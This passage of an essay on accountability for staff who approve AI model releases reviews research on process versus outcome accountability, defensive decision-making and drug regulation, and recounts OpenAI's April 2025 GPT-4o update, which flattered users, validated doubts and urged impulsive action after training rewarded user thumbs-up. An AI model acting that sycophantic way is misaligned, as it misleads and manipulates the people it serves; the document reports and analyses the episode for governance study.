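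The participants were role-playing and had not actually approved the drug, so a need to justify their own past choice can't fully explain the result. Armstrong attributes it to the power of the managerial role, and he tried to change it by making managers feel responsible to everyone with an interest in the firm. A safety officer who sees herself as part of the launch team might resist a withdrawal for the same reason, even if someone else signed the original approval.

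How the company released the model also matters. A company that runs the model on its own computers can restore an older version. But if it has published the model's weights (the numbers that make the model work), anyone may have a copy, and the company can't take them back. A signer who then learns of a serious flaw has little reason to admit it other than honesty, and Tetlock and Mellers's warning about situations where retreat is impossible fully applies.

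In January, the officer therefore has a reason to find problems because she will have to sign the form, but by July she has a reason to explain them away because she has already signed it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A release that OpenAI reversed within days is a useful check on this argument. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The update was sycophantic, a term that Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* uses for a model that single-mindedly pursues human approval. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI said 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

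The problem arose in training, when OpenAI combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One change rewarded the model for answers that users had given a thumbs-up. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The update then went through the company's usual review. Staff ran automated tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, and safety tests focused mostly on misuse by malicious users. Experienced model designers talked to the model at length, in sessions the company calls "vibe checks". Finally, a small number of users tried the update in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions.

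The automated tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. They did not explicitly report sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but none of the tests required before launch measured it.

OpenAI therefore had to decide whether to hold back an update with good metrics because a few expert testers felt uneasy about it. The company launched the update, but later described this as "the wrong call" and said it should have paid closer attention to the testers.

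Staff watched the early responses for two days, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt (the instructions the model receives before each conversation) to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. On Tuesday the company published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), in which it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It published the longer account on 2 May.

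People do not always defend what they have publicly approved. OpenAI abandoned the update four days after the rollout began and then published an explanation of its mistake. It could have defended the update instead, perhaps by pointing to the A/B test or by asking users to give the new personality time.

Reversing the decision was unusually easy, however. The AI company still had the old version and could bring it back in a day, whereas the drug company in Armstrong's exercise had no older, safer product to give its customers. The AI company had expected the change to be subtle and had not proactively announced it, so it had made few promises about it. The evidence was also hard to explain away, whereas a division with a few bad years might always recover.

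OpenAI's audience had also changed its mind. Users in the A/B test seemed pleased before the launch, but afterwards staff learned partly from user feedback that something was wrong, and agreeing with users now meant withdrawing the model. Pressure from a known audience can push a company towards the right decision as easily as the wrong one, so the reversal is weaker evidence of careful thought than it might seem.

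The episode also doesn't show how an individual signer would have behaved. In its longer account, OpenAI attributes the launch to "we" throughout and names nobody who approved it. An employee whose job depended on the approval might have argued for another week of data, or she might have pulled the update on Saturday.

The most damaging mistake came before the launch, when OpenAI had good test results but some testers felt vaguely uneasy about the update. Good results are easier to defend to almost any audience, which may have made them more persuasive, though OpenAI's staff may simply have trusted the wrong evidence. A signer who expected to be asked what the tests showed could have approved the update with a clear conscience, but one who expected to be asked whether any tester had objected, and how the signer had responded, would have had a reason to ask the uneasy testers what was bothering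 them.

OpenAI's promised changes would make that question harder to avoid. The company said it would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch. It also said it would treat problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality as grounds for stopping a launch, based on expert impressions, even when the A/B tests look good. Staff who know this before testing begins have a reason to follow up an uneasy remark while the launch is still undecided.

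## Should signers be judged by how they decided or by what happened?

Reviewers should judge a signer's estimate of catastrophic risk mainly by how she reached it, because catastrophes are too rare for results to show who judges them well. She can learn a good deal from results when the events happen every week, such as users getting past a safeguard. Experiments comparing process and outcome accountability seem to contradict each other, probably in large part because they differed in how often participants found out whether they were right.

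### The laboratory case for process

Most laboratory comparisons have favoured process accountability over outcome accountability. In a 1996 study by Siegel-Jacobs and Yates, people made probability judgments about other people's attitudes. Those who expected to explain their method judged more accurately than those who expected to answer for their results. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared outcome accountability to shouting "get a hit" at a batter, which adds pressure without telling him how to swing.

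In 1992 Simonson and Staw tested six ways to stop people from putting more money into a failing choice. As Pala, Vriens and Vennix recount in *Effects of causal loop diagrams on escalating commitment*, some participants learned that evaluators would look at how they decided, and others that evaluators would look at how well their first investment had done. After bad news, the first group committed less money and the second group committed more.

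This result has not replicated, so it is not a strong reason to judge signers by process after a release goes wrong. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the study, by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues in 2021, and classes it as failed. They copied the original materials as closely as they could and found no effect, even when they tried again with a stronger form of accountability.

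The advantage of process accountability also depends on the task. In *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011) ran three studies in which people made judgments from several clues. In elemental tasks, each clue adds its own amount to the answer, while in configural tasks, the meaning of one clue depends on the others. Process accountability consistently produced better judgments than outcome accountability in the elemental tasks, but not in the configural ones. The researchers argue that it helps people work out analytically how much each clue counts, but does not help with the more holistic thinking that configural tasks require. In two of the studies, the size of the effect also depended on people's analytical intelligence and their taste for rational thinking.

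Catastrophic risk often depends on how a model's capabilities and safeguards combine. A model's knowledge of chemistry matters much more if its filter is weak, and its ability to order supplies online matters mostly if it has that knowledge. A signer who must justify her reading of each test separately could explain every result well and still miss a dangerous combination.

Other results are mixed. Van Rinsum (2020), in *How to improve project funding decisions*, describes an eye-tracking experiment in which focusing on process led to better funding decisions than focusing on outcomes, though he warns that a process focus can also overload people with unimportant details. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and Helversen (2017) report no such benefit in the title of their paper, *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use*. Rollwage, Häusser and Schulz-Hardt (2023),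 in *Does holding decision-makers accountable make them less loss averse?*, found in two experiments that neither process nor outcome accountability changed how loss-averse people were.

Sluga's dissertation on accountability, *Hour of Judgment*, reports that the field has almost no independent replications. Researchers also don't know why process accountability helps when it does. One popular explanation is that answering for results causes stress, but Sluga knew of only one study that had measured stress, and stress levels in it were about equal under both kinds of accountability.

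Applying these experiments to companies raises a more basic problem. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, point out that participants in the process groups usually did not know what their evaluators considered a good method. Answering to an audience with unknown views encourages self-criticism, whatever the audience plans to judge. Participants in the outcome groups often knew the standard, such as the prediction of a statistical model. The process groups also tended to get an interview, which may have made them feel respected, while some outcome groups got only a bonus for good results.

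With a developer's safety framework, by contrast, the signer can learn much about what reviewers will look for. Patil and colleagues warn that when everyone knows the approved method, they may follow it because it is acceptable, even if it is defective.

### A tournament that favoured outcomes

*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) tested both kinds of accountability in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The experiment ran from August 2014 to June 2015 instead of for a single session. Its 1,850 participants could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether Russia would officially annex more Ukrainian territory before 1 January 2015. They gave probabilities, wrote explanations and could revise their forecasts at any time.

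Everyone first took a 90-minute course on forecasting, which taught them, for example, to check how often similar events had happened before. The researchers then randomly assigned people to be held accountable for their accuracy, their process, or an equal mix of the two. A separate group of forecasters was not held accountable for either.

The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast and what happened. Someone who gives the correct answer to a two-option question a 75 per cent chance scores 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125. A perfect forecast scores 0, a fifty-fifty guess scores 0.5 and a wrong answer given with certainty scores 2. The table shows the score of each group's average forecast. The last column shows the probability a forecaster would have to give the correct answer on every two-option question to get the same score.

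| What forecasters answered for | Brier score | Equivalent chance given to the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.411 | 55% |
| Process | 0.330 | 59% |
| Process and accuracy equally | 0.297 | 61% |
| Accuracy | 0.277 | 63% |

The process and accuracy groups differed by 0.23 standard deviations, which is usually considered small, and by even less when the researchers compared individuals instead of group averages. The gap between the accuracy group and people who were accountable for nothing was about twice as large, at 0.49 standard deviations. That comparison is less reliable because the people accountable for nothing joined by a different route and received neither training nor feedback. Training made little difference in a side test, but the lack of feedback could explain part of the gap.

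The process group made the worst forecasts of the three groups, which is surprising because the researchers had designed its scoring carefully. Half of each process score came from habits that had correlated with accuracy in the three previous years, such as revising forecasts often and including links in explanations. The other half came from trained forecasters' ratings of how useful the explanations were. In all three groups, people who reported using the course's guidelines more often were more accurate, and the process group had the strongest incentive to use them.

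A developer could easily repeat this mistake. If careful signers tend to ask for more tests, the board may start rewarding signers for the number of tests they request. Signers will then request more tests without necessarily learning more.

Process accountability did help people share what they knew. Outside forecasters who read a comment from the process group revised their own forecast 10.6 per cent of the time, compared with 9.9 per cent for the mixed group and 8.2 per cent for the accuracy group. About 85 per cent of these revisions were improvements, whichever group had written the comment. The process group's comments therefore persuaded more readers, but those readers' revisions were no more likely to be improvements. This is still useful to a company, because a signer's successor needs a clear explanation to learn from, not just a good score.

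Individual members of the mixed group were about as accurate as people judged only on accuracy, and the group's comments were nearly as persuasive as the process group's. The researchers tried only an equal mix, so the best balance is unknown, and hybrid rules for a developer would need separate testing.

### Why the results disagree

The tournament gave participants repeated chances to learn from their own mistakes. The accuracy group received a score whenever a question closed, about three times a month. Individuals in the process and accuracy groups did about equally well on questions from early in the season. The accuracy group pulled ahead only on later questions, so a one-hour experiment would have missed the difference.

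Whether it is better to judge people by process or by outcome also depends on how much luck and change the task involves. In many laboratory tasks, the experimenters know the correct answer and a good method for reaching it, so following the method carefully works well. World politics keeps changing, and no method of predicting it is reliably right. People judged on accuracy were free to drop a guideline that wasn't working, while those judged on process had a reason to stick to it.

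The result may also partly show that people get better at whatever they are evaluated on. The researchers compared the groups on accuracy, which one group was trying to maximise and another had been told would not affect its evaluation.

Release decisions resemble the tournament in that a signer works for years, models and attackers keep changing, and nobody has a proven method. But she may never see a catastrophe, so she gets no scores to learn from on the most important question. Chang and colleagues leave open whether their results would hold where people have fewer chances to learn from feedback. Making a signer answer for catastrophes may put her under all the pressure of outcome accountability while teaching her almost nothing.

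### How each kind of review goes wrong

Process review can become box-ticking. Tetlock and Mellers describe the fear that it becomes a ritual in which colleagues approve each other's work and analysts focus on looking rigorous. Reviewers may also miss an error because they think like the person who made it. An outside review of whether a company followed its procedures, such as the one Anthropic commissions, can find full compliance even if those procedures don't address the real danger.

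Process accountability, as Chang and colleagues describe it, ranges from assembly-line rules to open-ended requests for an explanation. For example, a reviewer with a checklist might have found nothing wrong with the launch of OpenAI's GPT-4o update, because it had gone through the usual tests, but a reviewer interested in the quality of the decision would have asked about the uneasy testers. Open-ended review is more useful for release decisions but harder to audit, so companies will be tempted to move towards checklists.

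Judging signers by outcomes rewards luck, and people can manipulate the outcomes. Tetlock and Mellers give the example of H. J. Heinz, where division managers received bonuses only if earnings rose from the previous year. The managers produced steady growth by changing the timing of shipments and prepaying for services, at a cost to the company. A signer whose bonus depends on accurate forecasts could similarly volunteer for easy forecasts.

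Even honest forecasts can be hard to score. If a signer warns that criminals will use a model for fraud and the company strengthens its safeguards in response, the fraud may never happen. Her warning would then look wrong even though it was valuable. Tetlock and Mellers list several such problems, along with the reply that rough measures with known flaws are much better than none.

Judging people by outcomes has one important advantage for safety staff. Someone who objects to a popular launch may look difficult or seem not to have followed the proper process, but if the company keeps a record of forecasts, she has a chance to prove that she was right. Tetlock and Mellers compare this to whistleblower protection laws, because it encourages people to voice dissent that their colleagues would otherwise suppress.

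### Reviewers who know how it ended

Even reviewers who intend to judge only the process tend to judge the result as well. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man had stopped working because of chest pain. An operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients died from it. His doctor decided to operate.

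The students rated the doctor's decision 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched cases, successes scored 0.70 points higher than failures. The students knew everything relevant that the doctor had known, so they could learn nothing about the quality of the decision from the patient's death. In the series of experiments, participants who were asked said that outcomes should not affect their ratings, but outcomes still did.

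Twenty students are a small sample, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people and found the same bias. This time different people rated the successes and the failures, so nobody could repeat an earlier answer from memory.

After an attack, a board that reviews the signer's process will probably judge it to be worse than it was. The board may read a tester's vague worry in the file as a clear warning. If there is no attack, it may never open the file. Reviewers could avoid much of this bias by grading the file before anyone knows how the release turned out.

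Baron and Hershey allow that outcomes are sometimes relevant. When reviewers can't see what the decision-maker knew, a bad result is some evidence of a bad decision. A board is often in this position, since a signer may have heard things that aren't in the file. The strength of that evidence depends on how common bad results are.

### Twenty releases without a disaster

Suppose two signers each approve 20 releases. The careful signer's releases each carry a 0.5 per cent chance of disaster, and the careless signer's each carry a 2 per cent chance. If the releases are independent, each signer's chance of a clean record is the chance that one release avoids disaster, raised to the 20th power.

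The chance of a clean record is 0.995²⁰, or about 90 per cent, for the careful signer and 0.98²⁰, or about 67 per cent, for the careless one. A clean record is therefore only about 1.36 times as likely from the careful signer, even though the careless signer is four times as dangerous. A board that initially thought its signer equally likely to be careful or careless should, after seeing a clean record, be about 58 per cent confident that the signer is careful.

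More releases would help, but far too slowly. A clean record would have to cover about 198 releases to favour the careful signer by 20 to 1, which would take roughly 40 years at five major releases a year. Even the careful signer would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one disaster in that time.

A disaster is stronger evidence about a signer's care than a clean release, but it isn't conclusive. The careless signer is about three times as likely as the careful one to have one disaster in 20 releases. If the two types are equally common and the board dismisses every signer with that record, about a quarter of those dismissed will be careful.

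Rewarding clean records would also do little to encourage care. Suppose the board promises a signer a $100,000 bonus for 20 releases without a disaster. Being careful raises her chance of getting it by about 24 percentage points, which is worth $24,000 on average, or $1,200 per release. An impatient chief executive could easily offer her more than that to hurry.

Real records are even harder to interpret. Releases that share a safeguard can all fail for the same reason, so 20 releases may amount to far fewer than 20 independent tests. A signer who happens to receive the least capable models will look careful.

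### Outcomes that happen often enough

Common events provide much more evidence about a signer than rare ones. Suppose that outsiders find a serious flaw within a month in 20 per cent of the careful signer's releases and 40 per cent of the careless signer's. A record of four such flaws in 20 releases would be about six times as likely to come from the careful signer as from the careless one. The same number of releases provides far more evidence about which signer is which, even though the careless signer's rate is now only twice the careful signer's, instead of four times.

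Forecasts of evaluation results could supply feedback even faster. Before each round of testing, the signer could write down how likely the model is to pass a threshold, or how likely outside testers are to get past a filter within 40 hours. With 30 forecasts per release, she would have 600 scored forecasts after 20 releases. The Brier score, where lower is better, would discourage her from overstating her confidence. If she is right 80 per cent of the time, she averages 0.32 by always saying she is 80 per cent sure and 0.365 by always saying she is 95 per cent sure. Someone else should choose the questions so that she can't fill the list with easy ones.

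These forecasts test how well a signer knows the model, but not whether the evaluation measures the danger. If a test is too easy to reveal a dangerous ability, she could predict its results perfectly and still approve a harmful model.

Misuse after release is a more direct measure of harm. The signer could estimate how many confirmed cases of fraud or attempted hacking there will be per million conversations, then compare the estimate with the count a month later. But the count depends on how hard staff look. A company that cuts its monitoring team in half may see reported misuse fall while actual misuse rises. To check for this, staff could plant some harmful conversations and measure how many the monitors catch.

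The number of patched flaws is similarly ambiguous, because a high number may mean that the model had many flaws or that staff fixed them diligently. A better measure is the share of serious reported flaws that staff fixed by a deadline. This share would be especially informative for flaws the signer knew about when she approved the model, since she accepted them on the assumption that someone would fix them in time.

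Near misses, such as an attacker getting past two of three safeguards, are rarer than ordinary misuse but much more common than disasters. They can show a signer, before anyone gets hurt, that she overrated a safeguard. But the link between these smaller events and a catastrophe is uncertain. A signer may predict fraud and broken filters very well yet know little about whether a model could help someone design a new pathogen. No frequent outcome closely resembles that danger, so reviewers have to examine her reasoning about it, with help from people who understand the biology.

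## When does personal exposure make people protect themselves?

People protect themselves when the choice they believe is best for the public is not the safest one for them. An experiment on drug approval suggests that careful thought doesn't necessarily prevent this.

### A drug that would save more people than it killed

In *Accountability amplifies the status quo effect when change creates victims*, Tetlock and Boettger (1994) asked people whether a drug was acceptable for the US market. They varied the drug's risks and benefits, whether it was already on sale, and whether participants felt accountable for their decision.

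Participants accepted a drug more readily when its risks were lower and its benefits greater. But they were especially unwilling to accept risk when they felt accountable and the drug was not yet on sale. When such a drug posed a moderate or high risk, accountable participants were also especially likely to put off the decision or pass it to someone else, even though the drug would save many more people than it would kill.

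These participants also thought about the problem in more complex ways. In Tetlock and Kim's personality task, complex thinking was associated with more accurate predictions, but here it was associated with delay. A signer can therefore write a thorough memo and still avoid deciding.

Tetlock and Boettger suggest that loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than equal gains, combines with a wish to avoid blame. A harmful approval is easier to notice than a harmful refusal, both for drugs and for AI models. Rollwage and colleagues later found that accountability did not change loss aversion, so the wish to avoid blame may matter more.

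The researchers caution against calling such choices biased, since a choice that looks irrational under one ethical or political view can look reasonable under another. The participants were also judging an imaginary drug and faced none of the personal consequences that a real official would.

For an AI developer, the status quo depends on the stage of the release. Before launch, the status quo is an unreleased model, which favours caution. After launch, it is a model used by millions of people, and withdrawing it is a change that visibly harms some of them. A company that launches a model every few weeks may even come to see the next launch as the status quo and a delay as the change. A delay then harms identifiable customers with contracts, while nobody can yet identify the victims of a catastrophe.

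### When the signer's costs differ from the public's

A simple model makes the direction of the error easier to predict. Its numbers are invented for illustration and are not estimates of real risks.

Let H be the loss to society from releasing a harmful model, and W the loss from withholding a beneficial one. If the chance that the model is harmful is p, the average loss is pH from releasing it and (1 − p)W from withholding it. Releasing is right when pH is less than (1 − p)W, or equivalently when p is less than W/(W + H).

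A signer who considers only herself replaces these losses with her own. If she would lose h by approving a harmful model and w by refusing a beneficial one, she approves whenever p is less than w/(w + h). The table compares the two thresholds for a signer with h = 9 and w = 1, with W = 1 in every row.

| Cost of a harmful release (H) | Right threshold | Signer's threshold | Signer's error |
|---|---|---|---|
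| 4 | 20% | 10% | Too cautious |
| 9 | 10% | 10% | None |
| 99 | 1% | 10% | Ten times too permissive |
| 999 | 0.1% | 10% | A hundred times too permissive |

If a model has a 5 per cent chance of causing the worst harm in the table, society's expected loss is about 50 if it is released and about 1 if it is withheld. The signer's own expected loss is 0.45 if she approves the release and 0.95 if she refuses, so she approves. If a model instead has a 15 per cent chance of causing the mildest harm, society is better off with the release, with an expected loss of 0.60 rather than 0.85. But the signer's expected loss is 1.35 if she approves and only 0.85 if she refuses, so she refuses.

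The person who signs off on a release is too permissive when the harm from a bad release, relative to the benefit lost by withholding a good one, is greater for society than for her, and too cautious when it is smaller.

The permissive error is the greater concern for catastrophes because personal penalties have a limit. A signer can lose her job, her savings, her reputation and perhaps her liberty, but her losses can't grow a thousandfold if an attack kills a thousand times as many people.

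If h can't rise above 9, a company could still bring her threshold down to 0.1 per cent by cutting w from 1 to about 0.009. It would have to ensure that she loses almost nothing by refusing, for example by protecting her pay and position when she delays a launch. But she would then use the same 0.1 per cent threshold for the mildest harm, where 20 per cent is right. The same personal stakes can't produce the right threshold for both an embarrassing chatbot and a model that could help someone make a pathogen.

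Her real incentives are probably worse than the table shows. If there is only a one in three chance that anyone will trace the harm back to her approval, her expected penalty falls from 9 to 3 and her threshold rises to 25 per cent.

The formal model also assumes that the signer is penalized for refusing only if the withheld AI model was beneficial. In reality, a chief executive who wanted to launch will be annoyed either way. If the signer is penalized for every refusal, she approves whenever p is less than w/h. If she would be penalized as heavily for delay as for harm, she has a selfish reason to approve an AI model even when she is almost certain that it is dangerous.

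Most people also care about others, which moves the signer's threshold towards the right one. How far it moves depends on how much she cares about strangers' losses compared with her own, so choosing a conscientious signer could matter more than increasing the penalty.

### How often managers admit to it

Managers make defensive decisions even where no law threatens them personally. For *C. Y. A.* (2018), Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer surveyed 950 managers in a large German public administration. On average, the managers said that 2.5 of their ten most important decisions in the past year had a defensive component. Eighty per cent reported at least one such decision, and 17 per cent reported at least five.

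One manager kept a senior colleague on the team even though he or she was fairly confident it would hurt the team and its services. Some of the services then stalled for 16 months. Another manager hired an internal candidate under pressure from superiors, though an outside candidate seemed better.

Avoiding conflict with colleagues or subordinates accounted for 35 per cent of the examples, and giving in to superiors for 19 per cent. Most managers did not consider legal consequences an important reason. By analogy, a safety officer might approve a model to avoid an argument with the launch team, not because she has calculated her chances of being sued. In that case, removing her legal liability would not help much.

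Managers reported fewer defensive decisions when their teams tried to learn from failure instead of looking for someone to blame. The correlation was moderate (−0.31), and all the factors the researchers measured together explained only about 13 per cent of the differences between managers. The answers came from one survey, so managers who were unhappy at work might have judged both their teams and their own decisions more harshly.

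Better evidence about causes comes from a later experiment in *Coping with uncertainty*, in which Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues (2025) gave workplace scenarios to 315 managers in a large organisation. The managers made more defensive decisions when the scenario had both a team in which people felt unsafe admitting mistakes and an inauthentic leader. An authentic leader could make up for an unsafe team. The researchers' first estimate was that defensive decisions cost the organisation 10.8 per cent of its annual revenue in missed opportunities.

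The managers in both studies were making ordinary organisational decisions, such as whom to hire. Neither study compared people who had to sign for a decision with people who did not, so the results are better evidence of how the atmosphere around a signer affects decisions than of how signing does.

### Doctors who could not be sued

Medicine offers a better test of personal exposure, because researchers have found doctors who treated both patients who could sue and patients who could not. Surveys alone make defensive medicine look very common. Artinger and colleagues cite one in which 93 per cent of US doctors reported defensive practices, such as unnecessary scans. They also cite an estimate that such practices account for about 30 per cent of US health spending.

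The measured effect is much smaller. *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) studied the US Military Health System, which costs about $50 billion a year, according to NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued*. Active-duty patients can't sue over negligent care in a military hospital, but their dependants can. Anyone can sue over care in a civilian hospital.

When the military closed a base hospital, its patients had to go elsewhere. Active-duty patients who moved to civilian hospitals gained the right to sue, which dependants already had. Comparing the two groups helps separate the effect of possible lawsuits from the other effects of changing hospitals.

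Frakes and Gruber found "suggestive evidence" that immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital stays by 5 per cent, with no measurable harm to patients. Much of the saving seems to have come from fewer diagnostic tests, according to the interview *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs*.

In this case, exposure made doctors do more, but patients did not measurably benefit. A signer who fears blame could similarly order another round of tests without expecting the results to change her mind. However, an extra evaluation of a new AI model may well reveal something, because evaluators know far less about new models than doctors know about common illnesses.

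### Surgeons who could choose their patients

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery. Surgeons could improve their published records by operating better or by refusing the sickest patients.

The second method, refusing the sickest patients, is tempting. Suppose a surgeon has 100 patients, of whom 90 face a 1 per cent risk of dying in surgery and ten face a 15 per cent risk. On average, 2.4 of them die. If he refuses the ten sickest, his death rate falls from 2.4 to 1 per cent, though he is no more skilled. Statisticians try to adjust official figures for how sick patients are, but a surgeon who has examined a patient knows things that the statisticians don't.

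Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, studied the report cards' effects using national data on elderly patients covered by Medicare, the public insurance programme. The report cards helped match patients with suitable hospitals, but they also led doctors and hospitals to select their patients. According to the University of Bristol's summary of the results, hospitals performed fewer bypass operations on severely ill people and gave them less effective treatments that the report cards did not cover. Overall, Dranove and colleagues found higher use of resources and worse health, particularly among sicker patients, and concluded that the report cards had made society worse off, at least in the short run.

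Publicity seems to have mattered. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012) cites two studies that found both patient selection and better care when surgeons' report cards were public, and argues that private report cards give surgeons less reason to do either. Public exposure can therefore encourage people to avoid difficult cases as well as to do better work.

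A signer at an AI developer can't usually choose which models the company builds, but she may influence what counts as a release. She could keep a difficult case off her record by calling a new model a minor update or wide internal use a trial. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) propose naming a person for every consequential decision about AI, including earlier ones such as which incidents to class as minor. They warn that reviewers who judge results instead of decisions will get "the surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing the sick".

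### Drug regulators under two kinds of pressure

Staff at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have faced pressure both to approve medicines and to refuse them. For a long time, the risk of blame pushed them towards refusal. Econlib quotes the former commissioner Alexander Schmidt, who said that congressional hearings criticising approvals had been "so frequent that we aren't able to count them". Critics complained that the agency was delaying beta blockers, heart drugs that they estimated would save at least ten thousand lives a year.

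In the early 1980s Henry Miller led the FDA team reviewing insulin made with genetically modified bacteria. In his account, which *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* reproduces, the team was ready to recommend approval after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. Miller's supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but refused to sign. If anything went wrong, the supervisor said, "think how bad it will look that we approved the drug so quickly".

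The supervisor feared a particular question from a future critic, and approving the same drug more slowly would have protected him from it. He evidently did not need more evidence. This is Miller's recollection alone, and he became a prominent critic of the agency, but it closely fits the definition of a defensive decision.

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and the agency accepted review-time targets. The current targets are about ten months for a standard review and six for a priority one. Having targets made a late decision count visibly against the agency, an effect similar to a higher w in the threshold model.

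Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found in a 2008 article, *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, that FDA approvals bunched in the two months before a review deadline. The odds that a company would later withdraw a drug for safety reasons were about 5.5 times as high for drugs approved in those two months as for other drugs. The estimate was very imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8, and FDA staff disputed the data. Difficult drugs may also take longer to review, which could produce part of the pattern even if no decisions were rushed.

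Some reviewers did report pressure to approve drugs. In the late 1990s Lurie and Wolfe, of the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, surveyed FDA medical officers. The respondents named 27 drugs that the agency had approved against their judgment, and six that they thought it had wrongly refused. Only 31 per cent of the officers responded, and those with a grievance may have been more likely to do so. The disagreements suggest that FDA reviewers no longer faced pressure only to refuse drugs, though they don't prove that the officers were right.

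The deadlines applied to the agency, not to individual reviewers, so this is indirect evidence about personal exposure. It still counts against the common assumption that nervous officials always say no.

### What would a signer at an AI developer fear most?

A signer could fear blame for a harmful release, blame for a delay, or her company losing to a rival. No study has measured which fear is strongest at AI developers, but the timing of the consequences suggests which one it is.

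If the person who signs off delays a launch, colleagues may complain the same afternoon. If she approves it, any harm may come months later or never, and investigators may not connect it to her model. Even when a release clearly goes wrong, the public may not learn who approved it, as with OpenAI's GPT-4o update. The German managers' reasons fit this pattern, since conflict with the people around them mattered more to them than distant legal trouble.

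Competition adds to the pressure. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a company that pauses alone could lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world safer. They also cite an estimate that Anthropic made agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many with commitments that run years ahead. Delay costs a company more when it has such commitments, and a signer who owns shares in the company bears part of that cost.

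Fear of a rival is hard to classify as either self-protection or concern for the public. If a competitor is about to release an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards, withholding one's own model may prevent less harm than it seems to, and a signer who cares only about the public should consider this. But the same argument is very convenient for a signer who wants to avoid conflict. Some safety frameworks let developers take competitors' conduct into account, so a signer could make the argument without sounding selfish.

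In ordinary times, a signer at a developer probably protects herself by approving a release. After a serious attack or a public scandal, she may refuse models that she would have approved a month earlier, even if they are no more dangerous, because she now has more reason to fear blame for harm.

A signer who answers mainly to a regulator would be in a position closer to that of the FDA supervisor. The regulator doesn't share the profit from a launch but will face questions about a disaster. A developer that wants to know whether its own signer leans toward approval or delay could ask what happened to the last person who delayed a launch and to the last person who approved a model that went wrong.

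### Self-protection that is not caution

Some of the most effective ways to avoid blame don't change the release decision, and the easiest of these is vague wording. If a signer writes that the remaining risk "appears acceptable in light of current evidence", no later event could contradict her, whereas critics could check an estimate that outsiders have a 5 per cent chance of breaking the main safeguard within a month. Tetlock and Mellers describe how people can excuse a failed forecast by calling it almost right or by blaming an unforeseeable shock, and vague forecasts make this easier. Vague wording hurts the colleagues who need to know how much monitoring to prepare.

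Protection from blame is more expensive when it comes from outsiders. Artinger and colleagues describe managers who hire consultants after making up their minds, so that the consultants can take the blame if things go wrong. The person who signs off on a release at an AI developer might commission a legal opinion or an outside evaluation for the same reason. It would be hard to tell from the purchase alone whether the signer wanted advice or protection, but the timing might help. An evaluation that starts after the company has announced the launch is unlikely to have influenced the decision.

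People can also protect themselves by passing the decision to someone else. *Defensive Administration*, by Battini and Decarolis, uses the term for public officials choosing a different course, or doing nothing, because they fear personal losses. At a developer, the signer might refer a difficult model to a committee, which refers it to the chief executive, who relies on the signer's earlier memo. The release would then have several approvals, none based on independent judgment.

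Avoiding bad news is more dangerous because it weakens the evidence. Markman and Tetlock (2000), in *'I couldn't have known'*, studied people whose stock investments had turned out badly because of events nobody could have foreseen. Those accountable for the investment were particularly likely to deny responsibility by saying they couldn't have known. The excuse was fair in the experiment, but a signer who can expect to use it later has a reason not to order a test that might reveal a problem, since she could then no longer claim ignorance.

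Drug companies had a similar incentive in the 1990s, according to Treatment Action Group (1995), an AIDS campaign organisation. The FDA could approve HIV drugs early based on small studies that measured indirect signs of benefit. Bad news tended to come from large trials that followed patients' actual health, so a company with an early approval had a financial reason to avoid running them. The group called this a "mandate for ignorance". An AI developer that has already released a model on good early results may likewise prefer not to pay for a harder test.

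Copying other companies is another defence. Tetlock and Mellers warn that people who answer for outcomes beyond their control may move towards the consensus, as investment fund managers do, on the theory that "they can't fire all of us". Copying can also lead people to take too much risk. Artinger and colleagues give the example of a manager before the 2008 financial crisis who thinks an investment is overvalued but buys it anyway because everyone else is buying.

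A signer who runs the same tests as her competitors and releases at the same apparent level of risk will look reasonable if something goes wrong. But if those tests miss a dangerous ability, several companies may release dangerous models at about the same time, each citing the others as evidence of good practice. Copying is useful when the company being copied is unusually careful, but a signer who wants protection from blame has no particular reason to copy that company.

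### When defensiveness helps outsiders

Some defensiveness may be desirable when harm falls on people outside the company. They did not agree to the risk, receive only part of the benefit, and have no say in the decision. A decision that is worse for the company may therefore be better for the public.

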